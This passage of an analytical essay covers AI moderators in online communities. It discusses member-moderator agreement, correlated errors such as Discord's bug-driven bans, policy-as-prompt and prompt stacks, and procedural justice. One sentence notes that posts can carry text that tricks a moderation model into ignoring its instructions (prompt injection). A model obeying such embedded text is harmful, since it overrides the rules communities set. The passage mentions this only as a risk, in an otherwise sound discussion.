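Members can support a rule but object to how moderators apply it. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 users of a large subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. For four of the subreddit's five commenting rules, more than 70 percent of respondents rated their support at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers then showed each respondent several real reported comments and asked what they would do as a moderator. The correlation between respondents' opinions and the moderators' actual decisions ranged from 0.14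 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

Members were only slightly better at predicting what moderators would do, and they greatly underestimated how often moderators removed comments. Many members therefore supported the rules without knowing how strictly moderators applied them.

Reported comments are more contentious than most, since at least one person thought the comment was fit to post and another thought it broke a rule. The correlations would therefore probably be higher across everything moderators handle. But Koshy and colleagues asked the moderators of 20 subreddits for access to their data, and only this team consented to the full study. The team had already worked on explaining its rules and decisions, so agreement could be worse in communities that have done less to explain theirs.

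If a community gives an AI moderator its rules as a written instruction, it gives the model the part that members already agree on. "Don't be rude or hostile" is a popular rule, and it leaves open whether calling someone "kind of a tool" is rude enough to remove. The model has to choose a threshold, and members who voted for the rule may dislike the one it chooses. (Whether they accept a decision they dislike is a separate matter, and it depends on more than agreement.)

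### When errors happen together

Some decisions are mistakes that hardly anyone would defend. A single model can make many of them at once, even if its average error rate matches that of separate moderators.

If each of 1,000 decisions has a 2 percent chance of error, the average number of errors is 20, whoever decides. If 1,000 moderators each make one decision independently, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total usually is from its average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4. If a single model makes all the decisions and gets either all or none of them wrong, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 140.

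Real models fall between these extremes because they tend to repeat a mistake on similar cases. Suppose the 1,000 decisions cover 50 kinds of case, with 20 examples of each, and the model gets each kind entirely right or entirely wrong.

| How the errors are related | Average errors | Standard deviation | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is independent | 20 | 4 | Between 11 and 29 errors |
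| Each kind of case succeeds or fails together | 20 | 20 | No errors 36% of the time, otherwise 20, 40 or more |
| All succeed or fail together | 20 | 140 | No errors 98% of the time, otherwise 1,000 |

A trial of the model could easily miss the problem. In the middle row, more than a third of trials with 1,000 decisions would find no errors, although the true rate is still 2 percent. The model's mistakes also affect everyone who tells a certain kind of joke or writes in a certain dialect, every time they do it, whereas the 20 mistakes made by independent moderators affect more or less random members.

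Human moderators are not fully independent of each other either. They train each other, and each subreddit uses one set of AutoModerator instructions, so the same filter caught every use of "entrenched". But that filter could do damage only in its own subreddit.

In 2026 Discord made the same kind of mistake across its whole platform. Its safety system compares uploaded images with known harmful material. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how the system wrongly matched harmless pictures, including chessboards and screenshots of Minecraft inventories. According to the company, a match should only pause a user's uploads until an employee has reviewed the image. A bug turned the pause into a ban. The same bug also stopped the system from lifting the ban automatically, according to the company's statement in Windows Central's *We've unbanned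 everyone affected by this bug* (2026). About 8,200 accounts lost access between May and early July.

False matches alone would have been a nuisance, because a reviewer would have cleared the image and the user could have gone on uploading. The bug made them serious by disabling the step that was supposed to correct them. The system that failed was the company's own and not a community's moderator, and Discord avoided calling it AI. The arithmetic is the same for any program that makes decisions in bulk. (Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports mistaken bans on Facebook and Instagram too.)

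### Consistency and correction

A single model has the advantages of being consistent and of letting its operator correct it everywhere at once. In a subreddit with 20 volunteer moderators, whether a comment stays up may depend on which of them is online. If those volunteers misunderstand a rule, somebody has to persuade them one by one, whereas an operator can correct a model with one change and then use the log to find and reverse its earlier mistakes.

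Discord's co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy apologised for the wrongful bans and wrote that "everyone affected has now been unbanned", GMX reported, but Windows Central noted that a reader-written correction attached to the company's post disputed this. Even if his claim is true, the repair came about two months after the first bans. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so a hundred or so wrongful bans a day are easy to overlook.

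The company acted after about 200 people lost their accounts over grid-like images in one weekend. Earlier bans had been arriving at least as fast, but this time the company seems to have acted because the images looked alike and a user worked out the pattern and posted it publicly. Errors that follow a strange rule like "no chessboards" are easier to spot than 8,000 unrelated mistakes, but only when the people affected can compare notes. People who lose comments because a model misreads their dialect may never find out that others have the same problem.

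Disputes between moderators have also helped people notice mistakes, and using a single model would remove most of those disputes. If one AI moderator makes every decision in a community and no person reviews its work, there are no disputed cases, however many errors it makes. Asking the model to check its own decisions would help less than adding a second moderator. Two independent reviewers who each err 2 percent of the time will both be wrong in one case in 2,500. If the same model reviews the same text twice, it could be wrong both times in nearly one case in 50.

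The consistency is also limited. When Alipour and colleagues put the same question to the open models in 11 wordings, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.03 for Qwen3 32B. For comparison, the best model scored only 0.11 above chance. Larger models seem to vary less, so wording may matter less for current ones. Still, two communities that intend the same rule could get different enforcement because they phrased it differently.

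More consistency across communities would not always be an improvement. Alipour and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.3 70B's chance of matching an individual moderator in a disputed case ranged from 46 percent in some communities to 60 percent in others, with the clarity of the comment and other measured factors held equal. Moderators in different communities evidently want different things, so if an operator changes the model to suit the communities where it matched moderators least, it may start making mistakes in the others.

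The reply is therefore strongest for errors like Discord's, where everybody agrees that a chessboard is harmless and the only problem is noticing the error in time. Disputes about intent or about how rude is too rude often have no single correct answer to apply everywhere. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. An AI moderator could do that with the cases it finds doubtful, but it would not catch the mistakes it makes with confidence. To find those, people would have to review a random sample of all its decisions, including the ones nobody has complained about.

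## How community rules are made, and what changes when they become a prompt

When moderators find that a decision was wrong, they can reverse it and also change the rule behind it. Communities build much of their rulebook this way, one incident at a time. An AI moderator would apply these rules, but it would also take over some of the work through which moderators learn that a rule needs changing.

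### From an incident to a written rule

Kiene (2024), in *Identity, Legitimacy, and Voice*, interviewed 40 volunteer leaders about how their communities adopt, apply and change rules. The leaders ran subreddits, fan wikis on Fandom, and servers in the Fediverse, the network that includes Mastodon. Leaders who agree to an interview may take more care over rules than most, and these leaders were describing their own work.

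Founders copy some rules from communities they admire, so those rules exist from the first day. Moderators add others after something goes wrong. The moderators of a plant-trading subreddit knew that similar communities made traders take precautions against fraud, but they held off because the precautions annoyed sellers. They made traders follow a safety guide only after the subreddit grew and scammers began taking plants worth hundreds and sometimes thousands of dollars. Kiene connects such delays to a theory from organizational research that leaders tend not to notice a problem while things are going tolerably well.

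Moderators often have to judge a case before anyone writes a new rule for it. A fan wiki for the video game Valorant banned speculation about the game, which was easy to enforce while rumours came from anonymous sources. When a rumour came from someone at the game's developer, the moderators discussed it and decided to allow such reports. The plant-trading moderators record their own decisions of this kind as "case rulings" in a shared document so that they can treat similar cases the same way.

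Moderators can widen a rule by how they apply it, without changing its text. One Fediverse administrator wanted to suspend a member for attacking posts about abortion funds, but the server's code of conduct didn't mention abortion. The administrator reread it and concluded that the ban on discrimination applied. That may be a fair reading, but the administrator had chosen the outcome before finding the rule, and members could not have predicted the ruling from the text.

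Rules also serve purposes besides controlling behaviour. A cybersecurity subreddit sends people with personal security questions elsewhere to remain a place for professionals. Some Fediverse administrators copied the rules of the large server Mastodon.social partly to show other administrators that they ran a respectable server. A model that followed a copied rule to the letter might enforce one that the community never needed.

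Leaders on all three platforms complained that members don't read the rules. One asks applicants to include "hippo cornflakes" in their application to prove they have read to the end, and most fail. Many members therefore learn a rule only when they break it.

Moderators may change a rule as they gain experience with it. A subreddit for Korean television dramas banned posts that repeated a topic from the previous 30 days. After a hit series dominated the subreddit for weeks, the moderators extended the period to two months, and later to about four. But the subreddit's rules had gone years without a thorough review because earlier moderators had no time. That changed when the team had free evenings during the pandemic. The leader of a wiki kept one rule because changing it would have meant correcting many old articles.

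### More rules, and what members think of them

Larger communities have more rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues' *Reddit Rules!* (2018) found that size was the main predictor of whether a subreddit had rules at all, and that its topic influenced what the rules covered. Art subreddits, for example, had more rules about copyright. Reddy and Chandrasekharan's *Evolution of Rules in Reddit Communities* (2023) tracked rules over time and, according to Kiene, found more changes in growing communities and fewer in older ones.

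*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as showing that communities add rules as they age. Both accounts can be true, because a subreddit that adds three rules in its first year and one in each later year changes its rules less often while its list still gets longer.

Leibmann and colleagues collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 English-language subreddits, which together produced about two thirds of Reddit's activity. Archived copies of the subreddits' pages from April 2018 to December 2023 showed when the rules changed. Subreddits with fewer than ten posts and comments a day had 4.3 rules on average, and those with more than 10,000 had 9.3. A set of rules stayed the same for an average of 378 days. (The moderation logs show more frequent edits, but they count every small correction separately.)

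To compare rules with members' opinions, the researchers used a language model to classify 3.8 million posts and comments about how communities were run. On average, 11 percent of these remarks in a community were positive and 32 percent were negative. After adjustment for size and topic, opinions were more positive in subreddits with rules about formatting and labelling posts, about voting and commenting, and about advertising and self-promotion. The share of positive remarks was 1.8 percentage points higher in subreddits with rules about who may take part. Rules that require certain behavior were associated with more positive opinions, and rules that prohibit it with more negative ones.

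These are correlations, which size, topic or other factors could explain. Conscientious moderators may write helpful rules and also answer messages politely, and members may like them for the politeness. A subreddit with many quarrels may have angrier members and also need rules that mention bans. The study therefore doesn't show that changing "No self-promotion" to "Share your projects on Fridays" would improve members' opinions of the moderators.

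The researchers also looked at 6,645 cases where a subreddit added a rule. Positive remarks rose by 0.6 percentage points and negative ones fell by 0.8, but both effects disappeared after about six months. Leibmann and colleagues suspect that members were responding partly to a sign that the moderators were paying attention. If so, members may give an agent less credit for rewriting rules overnight, because they would have no reason to think a person had listened to them.

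### How rules harden

A long rulebook does little harm if people can still change it, but Halfaker and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that Wikipedia's had become hard to change. Editors had become more likely to reject changes to the written policies, especially those proposed by newer editors. The number of active editors on the English edition also declined after growing quickly until 2007. Newcomers had not become much worse, but experienced editors were undoing more of their good-faith contributions, and newcomers whose work was undone were less likely to stay. The researchers attributed part of this to programs that helped editors find and reject vandalism quickly.

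The study could not rule out every other cause, such as beginners having fewer easy subjects to write about once an encyclopedia has millions of articles. But TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the parts of the analysis they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. They also found that newcomers whose contributions were rejected were more likely to leave, and that rules became harder to change as wikis aged. Those wikis were far smaller than Wikipedia, so the hardening of rules doesn't seem to depend on Wikipedia's size.

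Reddit's members cannot edit the rules, so how rigid the rules become depends mostly on whether moderators find time to revise them. Volunteer moderators can soften an outdated rule by not enforcing it. One moderator told Kiene that the team leaves up a post that technically breaks a rule if it already has 500 upvotes and 900 comments. A model would remove that post within seconds, before anyone could vote on it. Failing to update a rule would therefore harm a community more under an AI moderator.

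Rules can still change quickly when something new arrives. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, checked the same 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule about AI-generated content rose from 1,348 to 2,808. That was only 1.2 percent of the total, but among the largest 1 percent of subreddits the share rose from 8 to 17 percent. The rules were especially common in subreddits about art and celebrities.

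In Lloyd and colleagues' larger November 2024 collection, 55 percent of AI rules banned AI-generated material outright, 24 percent banned it with exceptions, and 18 percent asked members to disclose it. The researchers suggest that many communities find a ban easier to write than a policy that permits some uses. That seems likely, but moderators must still decide later whether a ban covers, for example, a photograph sharpened with an AI tool.

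In the same data, 68 percent of the subreddits had no written rules in November 2024. Many of these were tiny, and almost all of the largest subreddits had rules. But a small community that relies on custom would have to write its customs down before a model could enforce them.

### How a rule becomes a prompt

Before language models, a platform that wanted software to enforce a policy had to turn the policy into examples. People labelled large numbers of posts according to written guidelines, and engineers trained a model on the labels. If the policy changed, many of the labels became wrong, and relabelling old posts was often impractical. Policy-as-prompt replaces the examples with the policy itself, which the model receives as a written instruction, or prompt. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, who work at Spotify, describe the method and its difficulties.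 In a community, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The moderators write a rule for members, such as "No self-promotion".
2. Somebody rewords it for the model. The model doesn't share the members' background knowledge, so the new version has to say what counts as promotion. It may include examples of posts that do and don't break the rule.
3. The software combines this version with other instructions, in what Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call a "prompt stack". Instructions from the company that developed the model come first, then those of the business that built the product, and then those of its users. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one.
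4. The model reads a post and returns a decision, sometimes with a reason.

The rewording is difficult, partly because even replacing a paragraph with bullet points or changing the capitalisation can alter a model's answers, according to research that Palla and colleagues review. Reading a prompt doesn't show whether a model will apply it as intended, so the writer has to compare the model's decisions with people's decisions on the same posts. In the older method, thousands of labelled examples could average out a few misunderstandings, but a prompt may state a point only once.

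The ranking of instructions matters most for unusual communities. If a comedy subreddit invites members to insult each other but the platform instructs the model to remove harassment, the model may remove the jokes. Reddit's sitewide policy already outranks a subreddit's rules when people enforce them, but moderators can read that policy. They may be unable to read the instructions that a platform or model developer places above theirs.

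Members may not see the moderators' own version either. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may keep their prompts secret because they worry about evasion. A member could then follow the published rule and still lose a post under the reworded one. Secrecy has some justification, since people can also put text in a post that tricks the model into ignoring its instructions (prompt injection). The ranking should prevent this, but doesn't always.

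### What moderators learn by enforcing rules

Besides these technical weaknesses, Neumann and colleagues object that volunteers would lose expertise if a model handled cases for them. Volunteers draw on their knowledge of the community to apply a rule, and they gain more of it by handling cases. Losing this expertise would affect the feedback between enforcing rules and revising them. Moderators may also start rewriting rules to prevent the model's misreadings. The rules would then reflect what a model can apply, and would have to change again when the model changes. They conclude that models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their discussions.

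This argument has no new data and doesn't estimate how much the feedback would suffer. Kiene's interviews support its starting point, since the exception for rumours from the game company and the wider reading of the discrimination rule both came from people who were stuck on a real case. But those cases were hard, and removing the hundredth spam link probably teaches a moderator very little. The feedback could survive if a model took the easy cases and passed the rest to human moderators.

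Experience with AutoModerator also suggests that moderators can keep learning when moderation is automated. It has made many of their removals for years, and they have kept revising its instructions. But its mistakes are easy to recognise, such as a filter removing "entrenched". A language model's misreading of a rule may come with a sensible explanation, and a busy moderator could accept it without noticing that the community would have read the rule differently.

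Palla and colleagues emphasise the advantage of changing enforcement by editing a prompt instead of retraining a model. Volunteer moderators gain less from this than companies do, because most never trained a model. But testing a draft rule on old posts, as Rules Hub allows, could teach them more about the rule than months of ordinary enforcement, because they would see many borderline cases side by side. Palla and colleagues also warn that a model may interpret policies rigidly and miss the human context.

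Schneider argues for plain-language constitutions, a more ambitious idea because ordinary members could revise the agent's instructions. To change an AutoModerator rule, a member needed the moderators' permission and some knowledge of pattern notation. If the agent's instructions are the constitution that members read, there is also no secret version of the rules.

*Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026), an example text, includes a substitute for the feedback that Neumann and colleagues worry about. When the agent finds a serious ambiguity, it asks the members, who discuss the question and may amend the text. It also records its interpretations as guidance for similar cases. These records are much like the plant traders' case rulings, except that all members can read them.

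The procedure works only if the agent notices that a case is ambiguous. If it confidently misreads a rule, it won't ask anyone, and its mistake may become guidance for later cases. Amendments are also slow, because a change to the code of conduct needs at least ten days of discussion and three times as many votes in favour as against, while the plant traders' moderators can presumably add a ruling in an afternoon. The high threshold protects members from hasty changes but could also produce the kind of hardening that Halfaker and colleagues found on Wikipedia. No community's experience yet shows which effect would be larger.

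Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone reads the model's decisions. Moderators who read them regularly could learn faster than they do now, while those who never read them would learn only from complaints and what they happen to see. The worry is justified for communities whose volunteers skip this reading, as many seem likely to do.

### One rule under two kinds of enforcement

The rule "no self-promotion" is harder to give to a model than it looks, because its purpose varies between communities. A Fediverse server for Boston musicians limits promoters to two posts per event because its administrator wanted members to be able to find conversations among the advertisements. A community that bans promotion to keep out scams would need a different limit.

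The written rules may also differ from what moderators do. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on five platforms and spent two to four hours with each of 39 moderators and members. All 13 communities had times or places where moderators relaxed the written rules. One subreddit that banned self-promotion had "Promo Fridays", and a Discord server about UFOs had a channel where members could argue in ways the server's rules forbade elsewhere.

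Some of the researchers work at Jigsaw, a Google unit that was developing a tool to score comments against a community's written rules, so they had an interest in finding that moderators wanted such a tool. Their finding that written rules are a poor guide to practice is more convincing because they had less to gain from it.

Suppose the bicycle repair subreddit from earlier has the rule "No self-promotion" and a custom of allowing promotion on Fridays.

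| Case | A moderator who knows the community | A model given only the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new account links to its own shop in four threads | Removes the links | Removes the links |
| A regular answers a question with a link to a free gear calculator she made | Leaves it up because it helps | May remove it because she made the calculator |
| A member advertises a frame on a Friday | Leaves it up | Removes it |
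| A shop's owner praises the shop and pretends to be a customer | Checks the account's history and removes the comment | Leaves it up because the text reveals nothing |

The model gets the calculator and the Friday advertisement wrong because the written rule left out the exceptions. The moderators could reword it: "Remove posts in which members promote something they sell. Allow free tools that answer a question. Allow all promotion on Fridays." This would fix both mistakes, as long as the software gives the model the day of the week. Rewording the rule would not help the model identify the shop owner, because the evidence is in the account's history.

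Writing the exceptions down would also help newcomers by giving them at least something to point to. Unwritten exceptions can hide favouritism. Under the old arrangement, the regular's calculator stayed up partly because the moderators knew her, and a stranger with an equally useful tool might have lost the post. In some of the communities that Abonizio and colleagues observed, two moderators with the same evidence reached different conclusions depending on their standing in the community.

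But the new wording also stops the custom from adapting to new circumstances. Perhaps the moderators allowed promotion on Fridays because the subreddit was quiet then. If shops later filled every Friday with advertisements, a volunteer would probably start removing the worst of them before anyone changed the rule. The model would keep allowing them all until somebody rewrote the prompt.

Suppose a member whose bicycle was stolen asks for donations to replace it. It's unclear from the rule whether this counts as promotion. Moderators would probably discuss it and might record their decision. The model would classify the request immediately and might classify later requests the same way, without anyone having decided that it should.

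The moderators could add their past rulings to the prompt as examples, a technique Palla and colleagues describe. That would give the model some of the team's experience, but studies they cite found that models perform worse as prompts get longer. Training a model on the moderators' past decisions would capture more of their unwritten customs, but it would also copy their inconsistencies and favouritism. Neither method would provide a precedent for the first request for donations.

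If the model wrongly allows the request, everyone can see the post, and a moderator who objects will change the rule. If it wrongly removes the request, the moderators may never learn that the question came up. Moderators who rely on what they see in the community would therefore mostly correct the model for being too lenient, and the prompt would gradually become stricter even if nobody wanted a stricter community. Researchers could test this by counting how many changes between successive versions of communities' prompts forbid something new and how many permit something new.

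## Why members accept or reject a moderator's authority

Suppose the AI moderator in the bicycle subreddit removes the request for donations. The member who posted it may think the decision is wrong and still accept that the moderator had the right to make it. Social scientists call this acceptance perceived legitimacy. The surveys on AOL and r/ChangeMyView found that members often disagree with moderators about particular comments. Moderators depend on perceived legitimacy because a community could hardly function if every such disagreement became a fight.

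A survey can measure whether members accept a moderator's authority, but whether the moderator should have that authority is a moral and political question. The answers can differ. For example, nearly everyone may support a moderator who bans an unpopular minority, and many members may resent one who protects it.

### Procedural justice

The most influential theory of perceived legitimacy is Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice. Tyler, who teaches law and psychology at Yale, first applied it to police and courts. According to the theory, people judge an authority largely by how it treats them. They accept its decisions more readily if it hears their side, applies the rules neutrally, gives reasons and treats them with respect. They also have to believe it means well. People who see an authority as legitimate are more likely to cooperate with it and to obey its rules, even when they are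 unlikely to be caught breaking them.

Being heard seems to help whatever the outcome. Research on courts has found that people consider a procedure fairer if they know they can state their views, even if they never do. That would matter a great deal in online communities, where most members never have a dispute with a moderator.

Katsaros, Kim and Tyler reviewed in 2024 whether the theory still works when algorithms make the decisions. They concluded that automated moderation doesn't necessarily conflict with it and that platforms can build in listening and respect, even though a program seems poorly suited to either. Some caution is reasonable because Tyler was reviewing evidence for his own theory. But the conclusion is more plausible for a language model than for AutoModerator, because a model can at least read a member's objection and answer it, though it is harder to know whether the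 member would feel heard.

An AI moderator that reads every post depends less on voluntary obedience than a volunteer moderator does, because it can catch nearly every violation it recognises. Communities may therefore be tempted to neglect procedural justice, but members who resent the moderator can still leave or stop reporting the violations it misses.

### Who decides, and what they decide

Much of the debate about AI moderators assumes that members care who makes the decision. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* with 93 US Facebook users recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw four real Facebook posts that might have broken the rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation. The researchers had picked the posts mainly because people in an earlier survey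 disagreed about them.

For each post, participants learned whether it had stayed up and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. The researchers had assigned both the outcome and the decision-maker at random, but told participants this only at the end. Participants rated each decision on five questions, such as whether the decision-maker could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers combined the five answers into a score with a 20-point range. Afterwards, participants compared the four decision-makers directly.

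| Decision-maker | Legitimacy score compared with contractors | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | – | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | −0.8 | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | +1.0 | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| User jury | −0.7 | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher on legitimacy than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. No other differences in the score were statistically significant. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best because juries represent ordinary users, but 30 percent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

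Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more. Each step up a five-point agreement scale raised the legitimacy score by about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing the algorithm with the expert panel. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised the score by about 7.4 points. Agreement alone explained 27 percent of the variation in scores.

Disagreeing with a decision lowered the expert panel's score about as much as it lowered the algorithm's, although a study of 93 people could easily miss a small difference. This casts some doubt on the idea that a better process will reconcile members to decisions they dislike.

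The experiment isn't a fair test of procedural justice, however. The researchers varied the outcome as much as possible, on posts chosen to divide people, but varied the process only by changing a short description of who decided. No participant stated a view to the decision-maker, received a reason or dealt with the same panel for a year. The experiment shows that such a description influences people much less than a decision they dislike, but being treated well might influence them more than a description does. Outcomes would also matter less in routine cases such as spam, where nearly everybody wants the same decision.

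In their comments, half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, typically because they thought it had no beliefs or agenda of its own, yet they were split on whether to trust it. About a third mentioned how well or badly algorithms perform, while only 2 percent mentioned this about contractors. Their worries about contractors were bias and whose interests the contractor served. Members may therefore suspect an AI moderator of favouritism less than a volunteer at first, but lose trust in it faster when it makes an obvious mistake.

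Participants were judging the algorithms of several years ago. A quarter said algorithms cannot handle the nuances of language, an objection that applies much less to current models. But 42 percent thought groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. A community that replaces a team of volunteers with one model could lose some of that trust, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than any of the volunteers.

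### Human oversight and the chance to object

Some of the participants who trusted the algorithm most did so only if somebody checked its decisions or users could appeal to a person. In an experiment on bank loans rather than moderation, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found that the chance to contest a decision raised perceived fairness, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

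The researchers told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. They randomly varied four parts of the story:

- The bank either explained the decision or did not.
- The algorithm either worked alone or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either had no way to contest the decision, could send objections and new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide again.
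- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

The chance to contest a decision had a large effect on how fair participants considered the procedure. It accounted for 14 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Human oversight accounted for less than 1 percent, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Explanations improved participants' opinion of the information Kim received but did not, overall, improve their opinion of the procedure.

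Participants' ratings of procedural fairness did not differ significantly between review by the same system and review by a new person. This offers some support for letting an AI moderator hear objections, but an exploratory analysis found that participants considered review by a new person more ethical. Participants also thought Kim had little voice under either option. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.8 without a way to contest and at −0.8 or −0.7 with one.

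The benefit of letting people contest decisions may also be smaller than it looks. In the version without this option, the researchers told participants that Kim could not object because of time constraints, which probably annoyed some of them. Members who have never heard of an appeal might react less strongly to not having one. In earlier work that Yurrita and colleagues cite, Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for appeals and found that none improved perceived fairness.

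The result for human oversight has a similar weakness. The employee looked only at cases where the algorithm was unsure, and participants couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, including some who had read the version with oversight. Among earlier studies that compared mixed and fully automated decisions, one found that public employees considered mixed decisions about their work fairer, while another found no difference.

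A subreddit that announces "human moderators supervise this system" will therefore probably gain little approval from members for doing so. A moderator who replies to the member and shows they have read the post might gain more, but the loan study didn't test that.

Research on moderation itself gives some support for letting users respond. Molina and Sundar (2022) found that when people learned who had moderated a post, their trust depended on which ideas about machines or humans came to mind. According to the summary in *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), letting users give feedback increased their sense of control. Like Kim's right to object, feedback seems to work by giving people something to do besides accept the decision.

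### What explanations change

Experiments can show what people think of an explanation, but moderators also want to know what members do after receiving one. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) found that explaining a removal on Reddit can encourage people to keep participating. Zhou and colleagues point out that it was unclear whether those people had accepted the rules or merely learned to get around them.

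Zhou and colleagues followed what happened after 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They divided the accounts that posted the explanations into bots, moderators' personal accounts, and "modteam" accounts, which a whole team shares so that members cannot see which moderator acted. For each affected user, they estimated the probability of three responses:

- Self-censorship meant posting much less than before.
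- Resistance meant having an unusually large share of later posts removed.
- Compliance meant doing neither.

Bots had the best results. The average probability of compliance was 0.05 higher after a bot's explanation than after one from a personal account, and 0.08 higher than after one from a modteam account. The probability of self-censorship was 0.07 lower than with personal accounts and 0.09 lower than with modteam accounts. Resistance was rare and hardly differed between the three account types. The researchers call the bots' better results an impersonality advantage. They think people see a bot's removal as the application of a rule but feel judged when a person does the removing. They suggest modteam accounts did worst because users could not tell whom they were dealing with and assumed objecting was hopeless.

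Another explanation is that bots and people handle different cases. By the study's counts, about 62 percent of the explanations posted by bots concerned the user's account, such as its being new or having too little karma, compared with 17 percent of those that moderators posted from their personal accounts. Someone whose account is too new only has to wait, so it isn't surprising that most such people keep posting and stay out of trouble.

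The bots' advantage persisted when Zhou and colleagues compared removals made for the same kind of reason. It was small for formatting mistakes and larger for harmful or illegal content. But cases within a category may also differ. A bot might remove one comment for a listed word, and a person might remove another for a deliberate threat. Both count as harmful content, but the two commenters will probably behave differently afterwards. The study also measured only behavior, so it cannot show whether anybody considered the bots legitimate.

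Even if the impersonality advantage is real, AI moderators may not share it. AutoModerator mostly sends messages stating facts that a member can check, such as "Your account is two days old." The main attraction of an AI moderator is that it can judge intent, but a message like "Your comment was meant to humiliate another member" is an accusation, whoever sends it. Members will probably accept an AI moderator's removals for simple reasons as readily as a bot's, but its judgments about intent could cause as much resentment as a volunteer's.

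Longer and more elaborate explanations tended to go with more resistance, especially after harmful content. Messages that gave reasons went with less resistance when the problem was formatting, which the member could fix. These are correlations, and moderators may write longer messages to people they expect to argue. Every case in the data included an explanation, so the study cannot show how giving an explanation compares with giving none.

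The safest choice for an AI moderator seems to be a short message that identifies the rule and the offending part of the post, and says how to correct it if that is possible. A language model can easily write three courteous paragraphs about every removal, but these results give no reason to do so. A link to the general guidelines isn't enough either, since Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that such links reduced perceived fairness.

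### When members know their moderators

Pan and colleagues left out community moderation because they thought researchers should study it in the context of each community's norms. Their participants judged strangers' posts on a platform with billions of users and lost nothing themselves. A member of a small forum may have talked with its moderator for years, which could make the moderator's decisions easier to accept or make an unfavourable one feel like a betrayal.

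Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, offers a partial test because volunteers who live nearby review the posts. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler studied it in 2025, and the course slides *Psychology of Content Moderation* summarise their results. Users who thought they had been treated fairly visited the site more and reported more posts afterwards. However, they were no less likely to have content removed again, whereas earlier studies of Twitter and Facebook had found that such users were less likely to. The researchers suggest this may be because neighbours make the decisions, users know each other offline, and local disputes have more serious consequences.

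The result complicates procedural justice theory but does not refute it. Fair treatment apparently kept people involved, which a community may value as much as obedience. But Nextdoor differs from Twitter in many ways besides who moderates it, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of knowing the moderator.

Members don't automatically trust local moderators more. Morris (2020) reported in *Nextdoor's CEO wants to do for community what Jane Fonda did* that some of Nextdoor's volunteers caused new trouble for the company in the summer of 2020 by deleting posts about Black Lives Matter. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter considered punishment for illegal posts fairer on commercially moderated platforms than on user-moderated ones. People may think volunteers should judge whether a post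 is off-topic but still want someone more official to handle a crime.

Mastodon gives members another reason to accept moderation. Each server sets its own rules and can block other servers, so people can choose one whose rules they like. If agreement with decisions matters most, this sorting should make moderation easier to accept even without better procedures. Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, calling legitimate moderation nearly intractable while people with different views share the same space.

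Sorting works less well when many people arrive at once. Mastodon grew from 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in the two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and presumably many of the newcomers had not compared servers' rules. *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025) found that Mastodon's communities handled the resulting moderation problems in different ways, with less top-down control than a company would use. Members might accept an AI moderator more readily if they decided whether to use it than if the administrator installed it without asking them, though this is a guess from the theory.

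The survey finding that agreeing with the outcome matters probably applies to communities too, because agreement depends on the person judged rather than the judge. The ranking of decision-makers applies much less, because most communities have no expert panel or paid contractors, and their members would compare an AI moderator with particular volunteers they like, dislike or have never noticed. In a subreddit with millions of subscribers, few members could name a moderator, so they resemble Pan's participants fairly closely. In a forum of 200 people, replacing a trusted moderator with an AI would lose goodwill that the AI would then have to rebuild, but members of a forum whose founder plays favourites might welcome the change.

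### Does accuracy earn acceptance?

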